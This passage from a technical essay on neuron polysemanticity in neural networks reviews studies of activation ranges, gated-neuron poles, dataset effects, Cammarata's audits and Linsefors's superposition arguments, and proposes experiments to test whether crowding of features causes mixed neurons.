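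[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

If the activations for business news have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the range for business is 1 to 3. If the activations are normally distributed, this range contains almost 99% of them.

Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's output vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP. Such a coordinate has no read vector or nonlinearity of its own, so their results are evidence about whether firing strength can separate concepts, but not about crowding around a read vector.

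They tested the ranges by trying to remove one concept from a model. They selected the coordinates with the largest average absolute activation for that concept, then set them to zero either on every input or only when the activation fell within the concept's range. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their experiments. One dataset contains news articles in four categories, and the other contains encyclopaedia entries in 14.

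| Model and dataset | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopaedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Both methods removed the target concept about equally well, but the range-based edits did less damage to other concepts and to Llama's general ability to predict text. Llama's perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range-based edits and to between 11.6 and 12.8 when the researchers switched off whole neurons.

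Some of this advantage is automatic, because a range-based edit changes fewer activations. A stronger comparison would zero the same share of activations in a range chosen without reference to the concept. The edits in Llama also cut accuracy on the other news topics by almost half, so they were far from precise.

The width of the ranges helps explain the damage. Suppose the activations for two concepts have normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one concept also contains 93% of the other's activations. At three standard deviations, it still contains 31%. In Llama, the distributions overlapped by less than a quarter for only 4% of emotion pairs, and by more than three quarters for 42%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that overlap prevents their method from fully separating the concepts.

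A neuron can fire at different average strengths for different topics without having separate concepts in separate ranges. For one Llama coordinate, texts near the middle of its science and technology range were about computer chips. Texts near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport or world news. The coordinate could reflect a single property that varies gradually and happens to differ between news topics.

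In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) scored how well a neuron's activation strength distinguishes concepts. The score compares the neuron's activation distributions for several concepts and runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. On the news topics, the average was 0.34 for coordinates of Gemma-2-2B and 0.65 for features of a sparse autoencoder. But a neuron that responds to four concepts in four separate ranges would score 1, the same as a neuron that responds to only one, so the score doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron responds to.

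### Two poles and four combinations of signs

The two poles of a gated neuron can have unrelated meanings, so pooling them would make the neuron look polysemantic even if each pole had a single meaning. Cammarata therefore counts poles separately and estimates that roughly 90% of them have one main function.

Separating activations by sign is still not enough. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that distinguishes four cases by whether the gate input g · x and the linear input u · x are each positive or negative. They report that these cases sometimes have quite different functions.

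| Gate input | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, possibly large |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, possibly large |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, at most 0.28 times the linear input in size |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, at most 0.28 times the linear input in size |

If the gate input is 3 and the linear input is 0.1, the activation is about 0.29. If they are −1.28 and −1, it is about 0.28. The two examples lie on opposite sides of both read vectors but produce nearly the same activation. Weak activations of gated neurons can therefore be mixed for a reason unrelated to crowding.

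According to Shone and Dunlap, the "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations must occur when the gate and linear inputs are both negative. Someone who described the neuron from its highest positive activations would miss the negative activations, which add "John".

### The choice of texts

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which dataset is searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this early on in the language model BERT, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Like Haider and colleagues, they studied coordinates of a layer's output vector. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, while the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business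 card or a walkie-talkie.

Annotators read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a random selection of neurons, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was different from a random direction.

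Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences are close together, and each dataset occupies its own part of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar within a dataset but different between datasets.

Some of the apparent changes in meaning between datasets may also reflect differences between strong and moderate activations. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between datasets. In the rest, all of one dataset's top ten activations were weaker than all of the other's.

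Some patterns did hold at every activation strength. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. In a single dataset, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs, or about 17 tokens per neuron, showed a steady trend in all four datasets. So a neuron can have a consistent relationship to a few tokens across its whole range even when its top inputs suggest a different pattern.

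Larger and more varied collections of text reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the choice of prompts in response to the Goodfire results, and points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. A mode that is rare in ordinary text could be common in those situations.

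### Scoring a neuron by band and pole

The following procedure gives a gated neuron a separate polysemanticity score for each pole and each band of strength:

1. Collect texts from several very different sources, such as encyclopaedia articles, novels, computer code and online questions.
2. Record the gate input, the linear input and the activation for every token. Set aside tokens with a negative gate input, and divide the rest into positive and negative activations.
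3. Split each pole into bands by percentile, using all the sources together. Repeat the analysis with bands defined as fractions of the neuron's largest activation, since the two definitions can disagree about what is strong.
4. Sample the same number of inputs from each band, balanced across sources where possible, and score them with an outside encoder as before, so that 1 means "no more alike than chance".
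5. Set the neuron to zero in one band at a time, and measure how much the model's predictions change. This gives the band's share of the neuron's effect.
6. Score the strong bands of the two poles together, to check whether they concern the same thing.
7. Do steps 3 and 4 for random directions as well.

Suppose a neuron gives these results, with two bands per pole for simplicity:

| Pole and band | Share of tokens | Share of effect | Polysemanticity score |
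|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, strong | 1% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Positive, weak | 49% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Negative, strong | 1% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Negative, weak | 49% | 5% | 0.9 |

The average score is 0.89 when weighted by share of tokens, which suggests a very polysemantic neuron, but 0.33 when weighted by share of effect, which suggests a fairly clean one. Neither average shows whether the two poles have related meanings. If the positive pole is about chemistry and the negative pole is about football, scoring the two strong bands together could give 0.7 even though each pole is clean on its own.

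A single score per neuron might still be enough for comparing neurons. If weak bands are more mixed than strong bands in every neuron but rank the neurons in the same order, either band would work for testing the location claim. Measurement error lowers the correlation between the two bands' scores, so the comparison would have to correct for it. For example, if the scores correlate at 0.4 and each band's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the estimated correlation without measurement error is 0.8.

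| Result across a layer | What to do with a one-number score |
|---|---|
| All bands and poles rank the neurons in nearly the same order | Keep it, even if weak bands are more mixed overall |
| Almost all of each neuron's effect comes from one band at one pole | Keep it, but compute it from that band only |
| Each pole is clean, but the two have unrelated meanings | Replace it with one score per pole |
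| Strong and weak bands give reliable scores but rank the neurons differently | Abandon it, and report each band separately |
| The ranking changes with the source of the texts | Abandon it as a property of the neuron, because it also depends on the texts |

Scoring the bands separately would also test the location claim more specifically. Strong activations depend mainly on features close to the read vector, so the nearest-neighbour measure of crowding should predict how mixed the strong bands are. Weak activations can come from many small overlaps, which make up most of the sum of squared cosines in a large dictionary. If crowding predicts polysemanticity only in the weak bands, and those bands have little effect on the model's output, the location claim would be true of the neuron's responses but explain little of what the neuron does.

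## Other explanations of why one neuron answers to many inputs

If neurons in dense regions seem to respond to more unrelated inputs, crowding may not be the cause. The inputs may be related in a way the researchers missed, or the mixing may be caused by something else that tends to accompany crowding. Several researchers argued in 2026 that the field had been too quick to blame superposition, and their arguments suggest what to check before concluding that crowding is the cause.

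### Growth into related meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

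This account and the location claim can both be true. Suppose the features for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" lie in one plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The outer two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.17. A neuron aligned with "diy" has a cosine of 0.77 with each of them, and its sum of squared cosines is 1 + 2(0.59) = 2.17. The neuron is in a crowded region and responds to both outer features, which look unrelated. Growth would explain how it came to respond to both.

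If crowding is enough, two features can share a neuron just because their directions happen to be close. If growth is the cause, the neuron should also respond to a meaning that connects them, like "diy". Copies of the model saved during training would provide a further check, because under the growth account the neuron should acquire its meanings one at a time, each related to one it already had.

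This explanation is hard to test because people can find a chain between almost any two things. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about Cammarata's essay, illustrates the idea with a neuron whose chain runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. A judge who accepts that chain may accept any chain. A fair test would therefore include fake neurons, made by combining meanings from two unrelated real ones. If judges find plausible chains for the fake neurons about as often as for real ones, the chains don't explain why a real neuron responds to many inputs.

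### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Its neuron 4e:55 is well known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats also activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

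Older methods generated an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training set contains many cats and dogs, these images tended to include whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the process follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that suppressed the neuron.

If the neuron responds to a V in an object's outline, it was never polysemantic, and crowding isn't needed to explain why it responds to both cats and cars. A few striking examples are weak evidence for this explanation, because many objects have a V somewhere in their outline. A better test would measure the neuron's activation on rounded cars, round-faced cats and pointed objects of other kinds. If the explanation is right, the shape of the outline should predict activation better than the labels "cat" and "car" do.

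The car circuit comes from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and others, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers concluded that the network stored the car as a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. For example, suppose a car activates three dog neurons at strength 1, while each dog activates only one of them. A later ReLU neuron that adds the three activations, with a bias of −2, outputs 1 for the car and 0 for every dog.

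Cammarata now reports that nothing uses the combination. In 高's account, the team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides. Their signals go to later circuits for both cars and dogs, so the car circuit does use these neurons, but supposedly only for the object's orientation. If so, switching them off should impair recognition of cars seen from the front more than cars seen from the side. A bus facing the camera should also activate them about as strongly as a car does.

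Cammarata adds that the essay's author knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they studied compound words in language models. Three neurons that each fire for many phrases together identify "social security". However, the researchers combined the three activations themselves. To show that the model uses the combination, they would need to find a later neuron that does the same.

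### Whether less room makes neurons coarser

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused each one to respond to many inputs, the retrained layer, which has the same number of neurons, should have had the same problem.

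The result is a little less decisive than it looks. Cammarata also says the old architecture made the later layers "overflow", which could describe a local shortage of room. The tools changed along with the architecture, and 高 reports that the new tools made the original InceptionV1 much easier to interpret as well. Applying the old and new tools to both versions would show how much each change contributed.

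Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds. In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others covered various kinds of circles.

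Whether coarse tuning is a rival explanation to crowding depends on whether the network keeps the fine distinctions. A network with a single curve neuron may no longer distinguish curves at different angles. It then represents fewer features, so the space doesn't become more crowded. But several coarse neurons can preserve the distinctions between them. For example, three neurons can distinguish six angles arranged in a circle if each responds to three adjacent angles and shares one angle with each of the other two neurons.

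| Angle of the curve | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each angle produces a different pattern, and a later ReLU neuron can detect any one of them as long as only one curve is present. For example, it can detect B by subtracting the activations of neurons 2 and 3 from that of neuron 1. This is superposition because six features share three dimensions, yet each neuron has one broad meaning.

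Coarse neurons are therefore a version of crowding if the layer preserves the distinctions, and an alternative to it if the layer loses them. One could test this by training a classifier to recover the angle of a curve from all ten neurons in the narrowed layer. The narrowed network's accuracy at recognising images also matters, because a network that had lost most of its accuracy might simply have dropped most of its features.

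Even if the distinctions survive, Cammarata's results conflict with the location claim. The claim predicts that unrelated features share a neuron, but these neurons combine related ones. A polysemanticity score that only counts a neuron's meanings may not separate the two accounts, because it could rise as networks shrink on either one. The average distance between those meanings should rise much more if the network packs unrelated features together.

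Image categories may also be easy to merge. Kinds of car and angles of curve form natural groups, so a network with too few neurons can combine related categories. A language model may not always be able to do the same.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have a single main function and about 7% do two related things. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a few small samples examined more closely, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

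*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on several thresholds, including the cutoff for weak activations, and on whether that cutoff is set by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. They also depend on what raters count as one thing, such as whether they group closely related idioms in two languages. Imperfect tools can make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata regards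 the percentages as a rough indication and advises against optimising them or relying on their exact values.

The most direct published reply is inneratom-ai's count of how many neurons a model needs on each token. The count doesn't test the 90% figure, because a neuron can matter on many tokens and still serve only one function. To test the figure, inneratom-ai announces a separate labelling study. Until someone completes such a study, the estimate rests on Cammarata's own audits.

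Even if the estimate is right, there are enough unexplained neurons to test the location claim. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 3% of their poles is roughly 100,000. The location claim predicts that unexplained poles are in more crowded regions than poles with one job. Growth into related meanings predicts that poles with two related jobs have more close neighbours than poles with one, but it gives no reason to expect the same of unexplained poles.

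### Superposition in the stream but not among the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between Cammarata's and the usual one. Linsefors believes that typical transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare room. Linsefors gives four reasons for this view.

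One argument is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. *Circuits in superposition 2* analyses how to fit many small networks into one large network that is narrower than their combined width. For example, 100 networks of width 10 might share 500 neurons instead of having 1,000. Computing over several layers this way adds noise beyond what comes from storing the features, and the need to keep that noise smaller than the signal limits how much the network can compute.

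Linsefors also argues that features have to be compressed much more in the residual stream than in the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, all of which read from and write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, those features would have to overlap heavily in the stream.

A network could compensate for the noise with error correction, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worth the resources it would take. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests whether language models do it anyway. A correction mechanism has to suppress noise while preserving real features, so small disturbances should have less effect in arbitrary directions than along features. The paper reports this pattern in the residual stream, using candidate feature directions. Models therefore seem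 to do some error correction, which weakens Linsefors's argument that it isn't worthwhile. But the experiments were on the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition anyway.

The last reason is that, as Linsefors points out, Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) finds fewer working subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. VPD splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents and is designed to explain the model's behaviour on each input with only a few of them. If the layers performed more separate computations than they have neurons, a complete decomposition should find more subcomponents than neurons. However, the method could miss rare subcomponents or merge similar ones, so the count may be too low.

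An accurate count would not rule out polysemantic neurons either. Two subcomponents can each use the same two neurons, as in the earlier example where two neurons read at 45 degrees to two perpendicular features.

In the space of hidden activations, Linsefors's view rules out the popular explanation that neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber them. Polysemanticity would need another cause, such as rotated features or accidental sharing. In the residual stream, features still overlap and read vectors can point into dense or empty regions, so the location claim could be true there.

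The view suggests that a neuron's responses to neighbouring features are mostly noise, which training should keep weak. Finding that unrelated features often activate the same neuron strongly, and that later layers use each of them, would count against the view.

#### More facts than neurons

Language models store more facts than they have neurons, but Linsefors doesn't think this requires superposition among the neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) relate storage to the number of parameters rather than neurons. Storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, and they construct MLPs that achieve this rate without training. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, so a layer could store many more facts than it has neurons.

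An MLP that works as a Hebbian memory stores every association by adding to the same shared weights, so each of its neurons probably contributes to many unrelated facts. A trained model could instead recall facts by combining neurons with clear meanings. For example, it could recall that Paris is the capital of France using one neuron for France and another for capital cities. Shone and Dunlap's results are closer to this second possibility, since they found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

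### Small circuits made of neurons

If neurons are useful units, a small number of them should be enough to explain how a model does a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their method works as follows:

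1. Using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit, and fix all the others at their average activations.
3. On 40 new pairs, measure how much of the preference remains.

They call the result of the last step faithfulness:

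faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m is the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect verbs, and "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for none, faithfulness is 0.95. They also fixed the circuit's own neurons and left the rest alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and removing it eliminates the preference.

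Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' output. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features when contributions were estimated with a common method. A more efficient method called RelP, which treats the nonlinearities as linear for each input, closed that gap. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave nearly perfect results. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

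This is good evidence against the idea that features usually lie at arbitrary angles to the neurons. If the model spread grammatical number evenly over thousands of neurons, 200 of them wouldn't be enough.

Finding a small circuit for one task is weak evidence about polysemanticity, because the experiment identifies the neurons that the task needs and doesn't examine what else they do. The same neurons could also be important for chemistry and football. Superposition can also produce small circuits. If the task uses 50 features and the model spreads each over four neurons, 200 neurons are enough, no matter how many other features they carry.

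Arora and colleagues come closer to individual meanings in a second task, where the model names the capital of a given city's state. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. The same neurons could still have other roles in other tasks.

One could study polysemanticity directly by finding circuits for many unrelated tasks and counting how many of them each neuron appears in. Two random sets of 200 neurons from this model would share only 0.09 neurons on average. If circuits for grammar and geography shared dozens, one would first need to exclude neurons with a general function, such as those active on almost every token. If the location claim is correct, the remaining shared neurons should read from denser regions than neurons that appear in only one circuit.

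A single task also needs far fewer neurons than ordinary prediction does. In inneratom-ai's tests, the smallest Qwen3 model needed about 31,000 neurons on each token and the largest dense one about 187,000. These counts are compatible with the much smaller count for choosing between "is" and "are", since that choice is a small part of predicting text. But a neuron that appears to have one clear role within a small circuit may have other roles at the same time.

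### The case for superposition among neurons

The strongest theoretical argument that MLP neurons use superposition is that it could let a layer use far fewer neurons. Suppose a layer has to compute, for every pair among m features, whether both are on. Theorists have constructed a layer that does this approximately with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the input features are in superposition. With 1,000 features there are about 500,000 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100. Anyone who doubts that MLP neurons use superposition needs to explain why training wouldn't produce even part of this reduction. Linsefors's argument about noise is one possible explanation.

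Evidence from toy networks is mixed. *Computation in superposition* describes a network that learned to recognise valid combinations of first and last names. The network partly used the predicted mechanism, but some of its neurons used a strategy that did not involve superposition.

Another toy network had 50 neurons and seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the network's advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

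Researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, which fits the idea that those neurons combined several features. 高 reports the opposite result from Cammarata's work, where SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. The results may differ because of the layers or measures of breadth used, so a fair comparison would use the same layer, images and measure for both.

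Many researchers still start from the older view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context, but they focus on how features interact through the residual stream. Suppose one feature writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these directions, 0.6, is a "virtual weight" between the features, and it exists even if they are unrelated.

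In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and suggested that these weights were a by-product of superposition. That would be evidence of overlap in the residual stream, which Linsefors accepts, but not of overlap among the neurons. A few genuinely mixed neurons wouldn't refute Cammarata's view of most neurons, and Tigges and colleagues accept that such mixed neurons exist.

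### Widening one part of the network

Cammarata's experiments varied the size of a whole network or the width of one layer. Training language models that differ only in MLP width, or only in residual stream width, would distinguish between explanations that otherwise make similar predictions.

| Explanation | Wider MLP layers, same stream | Wider stream, same MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features crowd around the read vectors | Little improvement, and possibly more mixing if the extra neurons add features to the stream | Less mixing, because the features have more room |
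| There are too few neurons for the features | Less mixing | Little change |
| Neurons merge related features when short of room | Narrower categories, with related meanings at either width | Little change |

The experiment would again need a polysemanticity score based on the distance between meanings. Wider networks also tend to learn more features, which could use up the extra room. Comparing networks at the same loss would reduce this problem, but they might still represent different features.

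Accidental sharing also becomes less common as MLP layers widen, which makes the second row harder to interpret. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of accidental pairs. If doubling the neurons reduced sharing by about half, that would therefore be weak evidence for a shortage of neurons.
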